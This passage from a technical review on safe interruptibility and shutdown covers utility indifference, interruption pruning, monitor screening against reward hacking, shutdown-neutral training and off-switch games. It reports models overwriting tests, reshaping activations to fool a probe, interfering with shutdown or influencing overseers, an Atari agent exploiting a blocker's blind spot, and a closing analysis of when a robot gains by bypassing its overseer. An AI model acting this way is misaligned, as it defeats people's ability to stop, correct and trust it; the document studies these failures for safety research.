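Stuart Armstrong's proposal, called utility indifference, is a form of compensation. It adds a correcting term to the agent's utility, the quantity the agent acts to maximise. As Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, describe it, the term varies so that the expected utility of staying in operation always equals that of shutting down. If the agent collects the correction when it shuts down, the amount is

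correction = E[utility | keeps running] − E[utility | shuts down]

In the off-switch grid, the correction gives the agent back the 142 points it loses when it is interrupted. The direct path is then worth 42 whether or not an interruption occurs, so the detour to the button, worth 38, is worse at any veto rate.

If the payment is too small, the agent again has an incentive to avoid interruptions. The agent loses 4 points by taking the detour, so if interruptions come with probability q and the payment falls short by e points, taking it once is worthwhile when q·e exceeds 4. At the grid's actual rate of one interruption in two trips, that requires a shortfall of more than 8 points. At one in twenty, it requires more than 80, so an overseer who rarely interrupts can use a much rougher estimate of the right payment. But if a single press disabled the button for the next hundred trips, a shortfall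 of just over 0.08 points would be enough at the higher rate. Overpayment gives the agent an incentive to seek interruptions. If a four-step detour raised the chance of interruption from one in two to certain, the agent would gain by taking it once the overpayment passed 8 points.

In *Enter the Matrix*, Riedl and Harrison (2017) reject compensating the agent for interruptions because the exact amount is hard to compute and the designer must also attach it to the right states. Otherwise, disabling the button may still become the most valuable option. The right amount also changes during training, since an agent that has barely learned its task expects less reward from continuing than a skilled one does.

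Their alternative is to keep giving the robot its ordinary reward during an interruption. When someone presses the button, the software switches the robot's sensors to a simulation of its surroundings and sends its commands to a simulated body, while the operator steers the real one. Afterwards, a frozen copy of the policy drives the real robot back to work. The learning copy stays in the simulation until the real robot reaches a state with the highest reward it has ever received. The learning copy then returns to the real body, so it never experiences the walk back as a loss.

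The simulation has to be as accurate as the reward it replaces. If the task is harder in the simulation, the agent can learn to avoid the button, and if it is easier, the agent can learn to seek it. Riedl and Harrison report only preliminary tests in simple gridworlds, where a good simulation is easy to build. In one useful baseline case, interruptions began only after training. The agent's return fell to 5,655 points per trial, compared with 9,967 for a trained agent that nobody interrupted, yet it left the button alone because it had never experienced an interruption while learning. This agent looked up values in a table, whereas a language model may be able to work out what a button does without having encountered it in training.

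### Deleting interrupted experience

A seemingly simpler method is to delete the interruption from the training data, but its effect depends on how much the designer deletes. Riedl and Harrison note that if the software only stops recording when the interruption begins, the agent still gets a shorter trial and less total reward. Dropping the whole interrupted episode avoids this. In the off-switch grid, the direct path earns 42 points in the remaining episodes and the detour earns 38, so the agent has no reason to press the button.

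For a policy-gradient learner, dropping interrupted episodes works only if the baseline also excludes them. With a baseline of zero, dropping an episode has the same effect on the policy as scoring it zero. The direct path would then count for 21 points on average, half of 42, and the learner would still be pushed towards the button.

Deletion gets harder when several agents learn side by side. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of two self-driving cars on a road too narrow for overtaking, with Adam in the front car and Bob in the one behind. Both cars earn reward for arriving quickly and lose a little for following too closely. Adam often takes over and brakes, which slows both cars, but he doesn't dare to brake when Bob's car is right behind him. Bob's car therefore learns to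 tailgate, because the penalty is smaller than the reward for the time it saves. It learns this even though nobody has touched its controls, and Adam then can't brake safely when snow makes the road dangerous.

Giving each car a safely interruptible learning rule doesn't solve the problem. Suppose two agents, A and B, each choose 0 or 1, and both earn a point if their choices match. Left alone, B chooses 0, so A learns that 0 is worth 1 point. Now an operator forces B to play 1 nine times in ten. A now averages 0.1 points for choosing 0 and 0.9 for choosing 1, so it switches to 1, although no one has interrupted A. El Mhamdi and colleagues use a matching game like this to prove that Q-learners that see only their own actions can fail in this way.

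Their definition of interruptibility for several agents also differs from the one for a single agent. Orseau and Armstrong compare the agent with the best possible policy, but with several learners the best policy for each depends on what the others do, and learning may never settle. El Mhamdi and colleagues instead require two things:

- The agents keep trying every action in every state, even as interruptions become fully reliable.
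- Given the current value estimates, the state and the action, the probability of each possible update is the same whatever the interruption probability θ.

The second condition keeps interruptions from distorting individual updates, but they can still change the mix of updates by pushing the agents into some states more often than others. If learning could settle on more than one outcome, this can determine which one the agents reach.

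Agents that observe everyone's actions meet the definition if they use a suitable rule, such as Q-learning, and explore enough. In the matching game, A would keep separate records for "0 while B plays 0" and "0 while B plays 1", and forcing B's action would change neither. Agents that see only their own actions need a signal after each step indicating whether anyone was interrupted, so that they can delete the interrupted steps. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that with this pruning, these agents also meet the definition.

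The method can discard much of the data. If each of ten agents is interrupted on a tenth of its steps, independently of the others, only 35% of steps remain. With fifty agents, about half a percent remain. The method also fails when an operator intervenes without triggering the signal, for example by standing in front of a robot.

A worse problem arises when interruptions depend on how an action turned out. Suppose a short cut brings a robot to a cliff edge one time in five, and the operator steps in only there. Once the software prunes those steps, the short cut never leads to the edge in the remaining data. The proof avoids this case by assuming that interruptions depend on the state and the action, not on the result. Many real vetoes break that assumption, because people tend to step in when they see something going wrong. The paper contains proofs for agents with lookup tables but no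 experiments, so we don't know how much pruning would bias learning in practice.

### Screening and penalties in language-model training

The nearest experimental comparison comes from language models. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on programming problems where it could cheat by overwriting the function that tested its code. Passing the tests earned 3 points, and code that compiled earned another half point. An automatic monitor flagged suspected cheating but blocked nothing, so it was an audit rather than a veto. In some runs the monitor was a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, and in others it was a judge, a larger language model that reads the answer.

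The researchers compared penalties, which take points off a flagged answer, with what they call screening. Screening gives the flagged answer no weight in the reward update and leaves it out of the average against which the trainer compares the other answers. The researchers ran each arrangement with ten random seeds.

When a flag from the probe brought a fixed penalty, the model ended up cheating in most runs. It also learned to change its activations so that the probe scored the same text lower, by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. Screening eliminated this shift, but some models still cheated, using answers that the probe had never been able to recognise. Screening brought no benefit with judges.

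The probe caught 51% of cheats on test answers, which helps explain why screening didn't stop the cheating. A successful cheat earned 3.5 points, so a 3-point penalty at that detection rate lowered its average reward to about 2. Screening removes about half of the cheats from the data, but the rest still earn 3.5 points each.

When the penalty was heavy, growing with the monitor's score up to twice the reward for a correct answer, 40% of the runs collapsed into useless answers, such as a function that returned its input unchanged. The model had learned that it was penalized less when it made no real attempt.

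Results on other tasks were mixed. In a medical chat task, the model could earn reward by agreeing with a patient's wrong guess. Screening with a more sensitive probe and easier questions cut this behaviour by 22.4 percentage points compared with unmonitored training, while performance fell by only 1.2 points. In a task of writing short biographies, a similar combination cut invented facts by 9 points, but the same setup without screening did slightly better. Screening therefore seems to remove the pressure to deceive a probe, but the model still has a reason to cheat. All these results come from one small model and automatic monitors, not human vetoes.

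### Making agents neutral about shutdown

Elliott Thornley's approach changes what the agent prefers, so there is nothing to compensate or delete. The agent should care how well it does within a life of a given length but have no preference between a shorter and a longer life. Preference is defined here by behaviour, so an agent prefers an option if it picks it every time and lacks a preference if it chooses at random.

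To train this, the designer runs the agent through the same situation many times and pays less for a length the agent has already chosen often. The reward for collecting a coin of value c in run i is

r = λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) · c/m

Here a is the number of earlier runs in which the agent chose the same length, k is the number of lengths available, m is the most it could have collected in a run of that length, and λ is a constant below 1. Dividing by m means that a perfect short run earns the same reward as a perfect long one. The power of λ then raises the reward for lengths the agent has chosen less often. With λ = 0.9 and two lengths, an agent that chose the long length in its first three runs gets 0.85 for a perfect long run in the fourth and 1.17 for a perfect short one. The agent can't alternate between lengths because it can't remember its earlier choices. *Towards shutdownable agents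 via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) proves that the best policy under this reward picks each length equally often and does as well as possible within each.

Their first experiments used simple agents in a single gridworld. Cullen and colleagues extended the method to neural networks and language models. *Towards shutdownable agents*, a later account of that work, reports tests on Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Before training, Qwen chose the longer life with probability 0.995 and Llama with probability 0.789. After training on about two thousand prompts, both probabilities were within 0.02 of one half on new tasks, and the models almost never picked a poor option of either length.

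A harder test for such a model is leaving a shutdown switch alone when interfering with it would raise the model's expected score. Suppose a model scores 5 in a short life and 10 in a long one, with even odds of each, for an average of 7.5. Interfering with the switch lowers the score by a point at either length but raises the chance of a long life to 90%, for an average of 8.5. A model that maximises its expected score interferes. A neutral model leaves the switch alone because it compares scores at each length separately, and interfering lowers both, from 5 to 4 and from 10 to 9. The probability of shutdown doesn't enter the comparison, so the overseer could stop the model rarely or often without changing its choice.

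*Towards shutdownable agents* tested the models on 500 prompts of this kind, which were unlike any they had been trained on. Training lowered Qwen's average probability of interfering from 0.62 to 0.30 and Llama's from 0.42 to 0.23. Interfering was the most likely answer on more than half of the prompts before training and on fewer than 1% afterwards. Llama also became reluctant to delay shutdown when doing so required no sacrifice or improved its score at every length, which suggests that it had partly learned a simple aversion to such options. In an earlier version with a smaller Llama model, the prompts stated that the model could stay active longer by influencing a human overseer. Training cut the rate at which it tried to do so from 91% to 47%. The prompts were multiple-choice questions, which are very different from a working agent with a real shutdown switch.

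Making an agent neutral about how long it runs can make it less useful. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) illustrates this with a gridworld where a run lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that adds three more. An ordinary agent presses the button and collects both coins on the board. A neutral agent presses it only half of the time, and would still press it only half of the time if the longer run offered a thousand coins. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness leaves out this loss. They accept the loss because an agent that reliably chose the longer run would have the preference that might lead it to resist shutdown. Whether the loss is worth accepting depends on how likely dangerous resistance is without neutrality, and Thorstad thinks the existing arguments that it is likely need much stronger assumptions than their proponents have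 defended.

Neutrality also covers only vetoes that change how long the agent runs. If a programmer refuses a single command and the session continues, the agent runs just as long but may get an outcome it prefers less. The method permits preferences between runs of equal length, so it doesn't stop an agent from learning to get around such refusals.

### Learning from preferences instead of a task reward

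An agent resists interruptions because it loses reward when interrupted, so another remedy is to give it no task reward. *PARENTING* (Frye and Feige, 2019) trained agents to predict which of two actions an overseer, the "parent", would prefer. In an unfamiliar place, the agent pauses before acting and offers two possible moves, and the parent picks one or rejects both. The agent asks every time at first and less often as the place becomes familiar. With the standard setting, it asks half the time after one question there and a quarter of the time after two. In familiar places, it also records short clips of its behaviour for the parent to compare later.

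The test used the off-switch grid, with its 50% risk of interruption. After 50 questions, the agent's preferred route did not include the button in any of 100 repetitions. The parent would not choose a move that evaded an interruption, and the agent lost nothing it was trained to collect when an episode ended early.

Another of their experiments is relevant to the timing of refusals. In a grid where a wrong step could drop the agent into water, agents that learned from about 51 comparisons after the fact fell in an average of 47 times before learning the best policy. Agents that asked about 49 questions before acting fell in an average of 0.6 times. The human effort was nearly the same, but only the advance questions could prevent a fall.

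The parent in these tests was a program that gave perfect answers. The clips in the off-switch test were one step long, so a press of the button was impossible to miss. A person might approve an evasive move without realising it was evasive, and the agent would learn it as readily as any other approved move.

### If vetoes teach nothing

A veto often carries information, which most of these methods discard by making the agent indifferent to vetoes. Compensation also rewards the agent as if it had carried out the vetoed action. If cheating would have earned 45 points, making up the lost points leaves cheating as attractive as before.

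A result from Wong and colleagues supports the objection. They repeated the screening experiment with perfect labels, dropping every successful cheat from training, but four of the ten runs still ended in cheating. The labels counted an answer as a cheat only if it overwrote the tests and its solution was wrong. Answers that overwrote the tests but also solved the problem stayed in training and earned full reward, so the habit of overwriting tests spread, and nothing in training discouraged it. In later experiments, they paired screening with a monitor that flagged far more answers, to catch attempted cheats as well as successful ones.

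One option is to use vetoes only for protection and teach the agent some other way. Frye and Feige's agent learns from the parent's answers and gets no positive or negative feedback from being frozen. This requires a second source of instruction that is good enough on its own. Overseers who have one can leave the vetoes out of training, but many people press a stop button because they have no better way to object. Training with human interventions instead uses the vetoes as lessons.

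Designers could also make an agent indifferent only to the part of a veto that does harm. An agent that is neutral about when it shuts down can still have preferences about what it does before then, and a refusal could shape those preferences. Nobody seems to have tested this combination, and it would again give the agent an incentive to get around refusals.

Thorstad goes further and questions whether an agent needs to be indifferent at all. When a person asks an agent to stop, the request is evidence that continuing may end badly, and an agent that gives weight to such outcomes may then prefer to stop. Thorstad compares such an agent to a dog that would rather keep what is in its mouth but drops it when told to. Utility indifference would cancel this effect. As the request lowers the expected utility of continuing, the correction shrinks by the same amount, and the agent remains as indifferent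 as it was before the request. But Thorstad's argument assumes an agent that cares about human preferences or about the harm the person has in mind. For an agent that cares about neither, a request to stop is only a warning that someone may try to switch it off.

An overseer might also want things that indifference cannot supply. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes a stricter standard, Carey and Everitt's shutdown instructability. Among other things, it requires the agent to ensure that a shutdown command comes whenever the expected utility of not shutting down is negative, so the agent might have to alert its overseer to a danger that only the agent has noticed. An indifferent agent has no reason to do that, or to repair a stop button that has broken by accident.

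## Training with human interventions

A veto used for training can give the agent a correction to copy, a penalty, or both. A falling rate of interventions may be a sign of success, and researchers often report it as one, but the rate also falls if the agent finds ways to misbehave that its overseer can't catch, if it gives up on the task, or if the overseer relaxes.

### Blocking catastrophes in Atari games

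*Trial without Error* is an early example. William Saunders and three colleagues took three Atari video games and declared certain outcomes catastrophic. In Pong, the agent had to keep its paddle away from the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, it had to avoid shooting its own defensive barriers, and in Road Runner, it had to get through the first level without losing a life. Training had three stages:

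1. For about four and a half hours, a person watched a new agent play a slowed-down game. When the agent was about to cause a catastrophe, the person substituted a safe action, and the agent received a penalty in place of its reward.
2. The researchers trained an image classifier, the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions. They set its threshold low enough to catch every catastrophe if possible, at the price of some mistaken vetoes.
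3. The Blocker replaced the person for 12 to 24 hours of play at full speed.

Agents trained without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. Those trained with it caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, deaths on the first level fell from 0.005 per frame to 0.0001, but only after the researchers repaired the Blocker.

Other agents received the penalties without the blocks. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than the total reward an agent could get in an episode, so an agent could never gain by causing a catastrophe. These agents caused far fewer catastrophes than agents without oversight, but the rate didn't seem to be heading for zero in any of the games. The agents with a Blocker also improved faster and scored much higher, so the blocks don't seem to have hindered learning.

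In Road Runner, an agent can gain points by dying at the right moment, because it then replays part of the first level, where scoring is easier than on the second. The first Blocker stopped the usual version of this trick, and deaths stayed rare for a long time. After 16 million frames, the agent found a part of the screen where the Blocker didn't detect the danger, and it began dying there deliberately. Deaths rose almost to the level of an agent without oversight. The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the Blocker's training data and retrained it, which cut the average death rate by a factor of 20.

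This was avoidance in the narrow sense, but the agent didn't need a concept of an overseer to do it. It found through trial and error a way to die that was not blocked, and the extra points reinforced that behavior.

The failure also shows that missed vetoes are dangerous when they are predictable. Pronovost and colleagues found that their lander coped well with missed stops, but those misses were random, so no kind of misconduct reliably went unstopped. The Blocker missed the same thing every time. A count of blocked actions would probably have suggested that the Road Runner agent was improving. The researchers saw the problem because the game also counts deaths.

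### Forgetting when vetoes become rare

The agents that received only penalties kept causing catastrophes they had already learned to avoid. Once an agent stops taking an action, its new experience contains no examples of that action going badly. Its neural network keeps changing as it learns other things, so the probability it gives the action can rise again. In one agent that had mastered Pong, this probability still varied between one in a billion and 0.3.

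To check this explanation, the researchers counted how often the Pong agent with a Blocker attempted a catastrophe. The normal rate was 0.012 per episode, or about once in 80 episodes. The rate rose to 0.079 when the agent always took the action it rated highest, so random exploration wasn't the main cause. When the researchers switched learning off, the rate fell to 0.003, and to zero if the agent also took only its highest-rated action.

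An overseer can therefore leave too early, even after a long period of good behaviour. With the Blocker in place, the agent was blocked and penalised again each time it relapsed, so it relearned the lesson without causing harm. This is practical when a program does the blocking, but a person would have to watch a very long stretch of good conduct to catch each relapse.

*Trial without Error* gives a formula for the human time needed to train a Blocker:

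human time = seconds per frame × frames watched per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

In Pong, the person spent 0.8 seconds on each frame and saw an attempted catastrophe about once in 166 frames, so collecting the 120 examples needed took a little over four hours. After the agent had learned to avoid catastrophes, it attempted one only about once in 100,000 frames. Collecting 120 examples from that agent would have taken 110 days.

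Collecting vetoes takes the least effort while the agent still performs badly, which gives an overseer a reason to watch closely early on and keep a record. The researchers also suggest starting with agents that seek out catastrophes, or calling the person only when the agent approaches unfamiliar situations. The second idea works only if the program that decides when to call never misses a new kind of catastrophe.

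### Frequent interventions that fade

Later work in robotics mostly uses interventions to teach skills as well as to prevent harm. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes HIL-SERL, a system that trains robot arms on tasks such as inserting a memory card or fitting a timing belt. The robot receives a reward only when a classifier classifies the task as complete. A person can take over at any moment with a 3D mouse, steer for a few steps and hand control back.

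Operators use judgement rather than a formula to decide how often to intervene, stepping in often at first and less as the robot gets better and faster. Luo and colleagues found that the robot improved faster when people made specific corrections and otherwise let it explore. Their measure of the intervention rate, the share of steps under human control averaged over 20 episodes, fell to zero by the end of training.

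The robots succeeded in all 100 test trials of each task after one to two and a half hours of training on most tasks and six hours on the timing belt. The researchers compared them with robots that only imitated people. On most tasks, the imitators were trained with a similar number of episodes and interventions using HG-DAgger, in which a person also takes over when the robot does badly but the robot only copies the corrections. The imitators' average success rate across all tasks was 49.7%.

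Another comparison removed the corrections and gave the robot 200 demonstrations in advance, instead of the usual 20 to 30. Success fell from 100% to 48% on the memory card task and to zero on the car dashboard task, but stayed at 100% for flipping an object in a pan. These comparisons varied whether people intervened, not when, so they can't show that gradually reducing interventions works better than keeping them at a steady rate.

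A falling intervention rate is ambiguous here because the operator decides when to intervene. Someone who expects to step in less as training goes on may do so even if the robot hasn't improved. The test trials are better evidence of the robot's skill. Luo and colleagues make a similar point about their HG-DAgger runs, where the success rate during training probably overstated the policy's skill because people kept intervening.

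HIL-SERL gives the robot little reason to avoid interventions, because it doesn't penalize them. Its learning rule is also the same kind as Virtual Sarsa's, which ignores vetoes. HIL-SERL may also protect against forgetting, because it stores human corrections with the demonstrations and draws half of every training batch from that store, even after people stop intervening. Nobody seems to have tested how much this helps.

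The greater risk may be that the robot learns to rely on being rescued. Luo and colleagues warn against long interventions that repeatedly carry the robot to success, because they make it overestimate the value of its situation and destabilize training. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) argues that human-in-the-loop methods misassign credit when they treat every step of a successful episode alike. For example, a robot that jams a part and then succeeds because a person frees it may learn to value the jam. The paper proposes treating the steps that made an intervention necessary as worse, and correcting their values.

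The intervention rate also leaves out the time people spend watching. Someone may have stood by the robot, ready to intervene, through a final hour of training in which it needed no corrections. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the human labour in HIL-SERL as continuous during training and replaces it with automatic interventions.

### Requests for help within a budget

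Someone who supervises several robots can't watch them all, so some methods let the robot decide when to hand over control. This resembles deference, except that a separate rule built by the designers makes the decision. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, start from a budget, the share of steps at which the robot may ask for help. In their main experiments it was 1%. The robot asks in either of two situations:

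- The state is novel. Several copies of the policy, each trained on a different sample of the data, disagree about what to do.
- The state is risky. A separate network, trained to predict success, gives the robot a low chance of finishing the task.

The program sets each threshold so that about 1% of the states visited so far would exceed it. The human keeps control until the robot's proposed actions are close to the human's and its estimated risk is below the median.

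The simulated task was to thread a ring over a peg. During training, novelty triggered a request for help on 1.15% of steps and risk on 0.79%. The robot trained with ThriftyDAgger succeeded alone in 73 of 100 trials, compared with 57 for HG-DAgger, where the person chose when to step in. ThriftyDAgger used fewer interventions per successful training episode (0.88 against 1.49), but the interventions lasted longer and involved about twice as many human actions. Part of its advantage may therefore come from having more corrections to copy.

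With a budget of this kind, the number of requests is a poor measure of how good the policy is, because some states always rank among the riskiest 1%, even for an excellent robot. When Hoque and colleagues allowed requests after training, the best policy asked for help 1.35 times per successful episode, more often than during training, and completed all 20 trials. A version without the novelty test asked only 0.33 times per successful episode but completed just 12 of 20. It made the fewest requests of any method because it didn't detect when it needed help. The averages also exclude failed episodes, so they don't show how often that robot failed without asking.

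*Physical AI* (2026), a survey, notes that this approach depends on the quality of its estimates of novelty and risk. If the standard for asking is fixed, the robot can also keep requesting help after it has learned what to do. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) proposes AIM, a method that learns when an expert would step in. It trains a network to output −1 for the expert's actions and +1 for the robot's actions where they differ noticeably from the expert's. The robot asks for help when the output is high. As the robot's actions come to match the expert's, the output falls and the robot asks less often, without a preset schedule.

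Cai and colleagues compared the methods on simulated driving and on navigating a grid of rooms. Each method had a limit of 2,000 steps of the expert's attention. When the expert decided when to step in, every step spent watching counted toward the limit. One of the methods, PVP, learns from takeovers in a way that discourages the need for more of them.

| Method | Who starts an intervention | Driving: intervention rate | Driving: success alone | Rooms: intervention rate | Rooms: success alone |
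|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | Expert | 45% | 61% | 12% | 20% |
| PVP | Expert | 19% | 62% | 12% | 34% |
| ThriftyDAgger | Robot | 21% | 58% | 27% | 42% |
| AIM | Robot | 24% | 82% | 9% | 63% |

In the driving task, PVP had the lowest intervention rate, but its policy succeeded 20 percentage points less often than AIM's. HG-DAgger needed more than twice as many interventions as PVP and performed about as well. In the rooms task, the method with the fewest interventions also performed best. The expert in both tasks was a trained neural network, so fatigue and inconsistency didn't affect its interventions.

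How an intervention ends may also matter. *AutoIntervene* (2026) describes a system that returns control to the robot once its situation and proposed action both resemble the demonstrations again. After two rounds of such corrections, average success over seven tasks rose by 49.1 percentage points. Robots gained less when operators switched control by hand or recorded complete new demonstrations, and the new demonstrations took almost four times as much recording. Robots seem to learn more per minute from short interventions focused on the failure and the recovery than from long ones.

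In both ThriftyDAgger and AIM, the policy learns only by imitating the expert, so the robot gains nothing by asking for help less often. If each request were penalised and a reward-maximising agent controlled the requests, the agent could raise its reward by asking less, whether or not it had become more competent.

### Interventions as negative reward

Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLIF*, use human interventions as the robot's only source of reward. The step just before a person takes over gets a reward of −1 and every other step gets 0, so the robot learns to act so that people don't step in. The person doesn't need to be good at the task, because people can often recognise a mistake that they couldn't correct well themselves.

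In simulation, a program judged each of the robot's actions. If the expert's action was better by more than a set margin, the program intervened with a probability of about 95%, and otherwise with a probability of about 5%. The experiments also included an overseer that intervened at random. Separately, Luo and colleagues varied how well the expert steered after taking over. For a simulated walking robot, with 100 as the score of a good reference policy, the results were:

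| Expert's own score | Interventions aimed at bad actions | Random interventions |
|---|---|---|
| About 110 | 109 | 107 |
| About 70 | 100 | 76 |
| About 20 | 103 | 19 |

With random interventions, the robot performed about as well as the expert who took over. This is likely because steps under expert control are not penalized, so the robot learns to prefer the expert's actions even though the timing of the interventions carries no information. With well-aimed interventions, it learned to walk well even from an expert who could hardly walk. The random results varied widely between runs, and the pattern was less clear on two other tasks, but well-aimed interventions scored higher in every case.

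This is one of the few experiments to change the timing of interventions while keeping the learning method and the expert the same, but the rate of interventions also varied. The random schedules kept the expert in control for a fixed share of steps (30%, 50% or 85%), while aimed interventions became rarer as the robot improved.

For this kind of training, an overseer's judgement about when to step in seems to matter more than their skill at steering. The walking robot scored 103 when a poor steerer intervened with good judgement. When a good steerer intervened with poor judgement, it averaged 79, with very large differences between runs.

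Luo and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the learned policy can fall short of the best one:

V(best) − V(learned) ≤ min[V(best) − V(judge), V(best) − V(expert)] + δε/(1 − γ)

V is the expected return under the true reward, which the robot never observes. The "judge" is the policy behind the overseer's judgement, and the "expert" is the policy that steers. The overseer tolerates actions up to δ worse than its own. ε measures how often the learned policy departs from the judge or the expert. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the highest possible return is 100. If δ is 0.1 and ε is 0.2, the last term adds only 2 points.

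The proof allows some mistaken and missed interventions, as long as the overseer gets each decision right more than half the time. But it assumes that the overseer applies this standard in every state. Many people don't, because they watch closely near danger and relax elsewhere. Pronovost and colleagues' landers, which never landed, were trained with RLIF under an overseer that intervened only near the ground.

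They also explain why. Once RLIF has found the actions that avoid interventions, its reward is the same for all of them, so it has no reason to choose one over another. Its learning algorithm favours variety and therefore spreads its choices as evenly as it can. Their alternative, RIFT, starts from an earlier policy π₀ that already knows something about the task. It maximises the discounted sum of

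−φ(s, a) − ω·KL(π, π₀)

where φ(s, a) is the probability of an intervention, KL measures how far the new policy π has moved from π₀, and ω sets how much that distance counts. With a small ω, the robot first avoids interventions and then stays as close as it can to what it did before. RIFT learned to land.

RIFT was also less affected than RLIF when the emergency stop came several steps late, as it would with a person's reaction time. The delay puts the penalty on the wrong action, which hurt RLIF's performance. But RIFT can't supply knowledge that neither of its sources contains. When the researchers gave it an earlier policy that had learned only from interventions and had a success rate of nearly 50%, RIFT brought no meaningful improvement.

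Luo and colleagues tested RLIF with a human operator on two real tasks. The robot learned to insert a peg in 20 minutes and succeeded in all 20 trials. It also learned to unfold a cloth, succeeding in 19 of 20. The operator intervened whenever the robot seemed to be doing badly, not just when it was in danger, so avoiding interventions meant doing the task. An overseer who wants to teach with penalties alone has to penalize idleness as well as harm.

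### Telling improvement from avoidance

The intervention rate alone can't show why people intervened less often. One useful check is to run the robot without interventions and count its successes. *ReF-HIL* (2026), another system for training robot arms, reports the intervention rate during training separately from the final policy's success without help. This check would expose the lander that never lands, and could also expose a robot that depends on human help.

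Another check is to have an independent judge look for errors, including those that drew no intervention. Cai and colleagues did something similar. At moments when their expert would brake suddenly or turn sharply, they recorded how often the robot's action differed from the expert's, whether or not the expert was in control. This rate of disagreement fell faster with AIM than with ThriftyDAgger, so AIM's requests for help became rarer as its driving improved at the most important moments.

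Together, the two checks separate the main explanations for a falling rate:

| Success without interventions | Errors found by an independent judge | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Fall | The policy has improved |
| Stays low | Fall | The agent avoids interventions by not doing the task |
| Rises or stays low | Stay the same or rise | The agent has found errors the overseer misses, or the overseer has relaxed |

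Researchers could distinguish the two possibilities in the last row by showing the original overseer recordings from early and late in training, in random order. If the overseer had only relaxed, they would now object to the late errors, but if the agent had found their blind spots, they would miss those errors again.

The human intervention rate is harder to interpret when some interventions are automated. *UniIntervene++* (2026) trains a second program to take over from the robot's policy, and a person can override both. The paper's human intervention rate counts only the steps under human control, so a low rate could mean that the policy has become competent or that the second program controls many of the steps. Researchers would need to report both kinds of takeover to show which is the case.

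Even a robot that passes both checks might undermine oversight if it could. The robot arms couldn't disable the mouse or hide from the operator, and the Road Runner agent evaded a classifier rather than a person. Hoque and colleagues leave the effect of different budgets to future work. The missing experiment on veto schedules could give groups of robots the same number of equally accurate vetoes, concentrated early for some groups and spread evenly for others. It could then give every robot a way to escape its overseer and count how many use it.

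## When a veto is information: assistance games

In the training methods described so far, a veto affects an agent by changing its reward, its training data or the actions it copies. In an assistance game, a veto is instead evidence about what the machine should be doing, because the human and the machine share the human's goal but only the human knows what it is. A machine that reasons this way has an incentive to keep its off switch working even if there were no penalty for disabling it. The incentive depends on how accurate the vetoes are, and it weakens as the machine becomes more confident about the goal.

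### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, analyse the simplest case. A robot is considering a single action that is worth U to the human. The human knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over its possible values. The robot can do one of three things:

- Act at once, bypassing the human. The payoff is U.
- Switch itself off. The payoff is 0.
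- Announce the action and wait. The payoff is U if the human approves and 0 if the human presses the off switch.

The robot aims to maximise the human's utility, so both receive the same payoff. A rational human approves when U is positive and vetoes when it is negative, so the expected payoff from waiting is E[max(U, 0)]. A robot that decides alone can expect at most max(E[U], 0), the better of acting and switching off. Waiting is never worse, because the human, unlike the robot, knows U when choosing. It is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

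Suppose the action's utility U is +4 with probability 0.6 and −5 otherwise. Acting immediately has an expected value of 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 5 = 0.4. Waiting for the human's decision raises this to 0.6 × 4 = 2.4, because the human stops the action when U is negative. Even a robot that is certain the action is good has no reason to disable the off switch if the human is rational, since it expects approval and loses nothing by waiting.

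The result depends on the link between the human's choice and U. If the human approves with a fixed probability p regardless of U, waiting is worth p·E[U]. That is less than acting when E[U] is positive and less than switching off when it is negative. In the example, if the human tossed a coin, waiting would be worth 0.2, half as much as acting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare such vetoes to lightning. The interruptions in the off-switch grid are of this kind, so a robot whose only objective was to help someone reach the goal would also have a reason to press the button there.

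### How many mistakes deference can survive

Most overseers fall somewhere between the rational human and the coin toss. If the human errs with probability e, whether the action is good or bad, waiting in the example is worth

0.6 × 4 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 5 × e = 2.4 − 4.4e

This beats acting as long as e is below about 0.45, so a robot this unsure should defer to almost anyone who does better than chance. The limit falls quickly as the robot becomes more confident:

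| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting for a perfect human | Highest error rate at which waiting pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 2.40 | 45% |
| 0.80 | 2.20 | 3.20 | 24% |
| 0.95 | 3.55 | 3.80 | 6% |
| 0.99 | 3.91 | 3.96 | 1.2% |

When justified vetoes are rare, a few mistaken ones are enough to make a robot stop deferring to the human. A robot whose proposals are good 99% of the time does better by bypassing a human who errs more than once in 80 decisions.

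The reason is that acting and waiting lead to the same result whenever the human approves, so the difference in their expected value is P(veto) × E[U | veto]. The robot should wait only if a veto would persuade it that the action is bad on average. If the human errs one time in ten, a veto raises the probability that the action is bad from 40% to 86% for the robot that starts 60% confident that the action is good. For the robot that starts 95% confident, a veto raises that probability from 5% to only 32%, and the action still looks worth 1.1 points. That robot would correctly regard most vetoes as mistakes.

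With these payoffs, waiting is no longer worthwhile for the robot once more than five in nine vetoes are mistaken, whatever it believed beforehand. If the overseer's error rates stay constant, the share of mistaken vetoes will eventually pass that threshold as the agent improves. Mistaken vetoes then give an agent that only wants to help a reason to escape, as they did for the self-interested agent in the small model.

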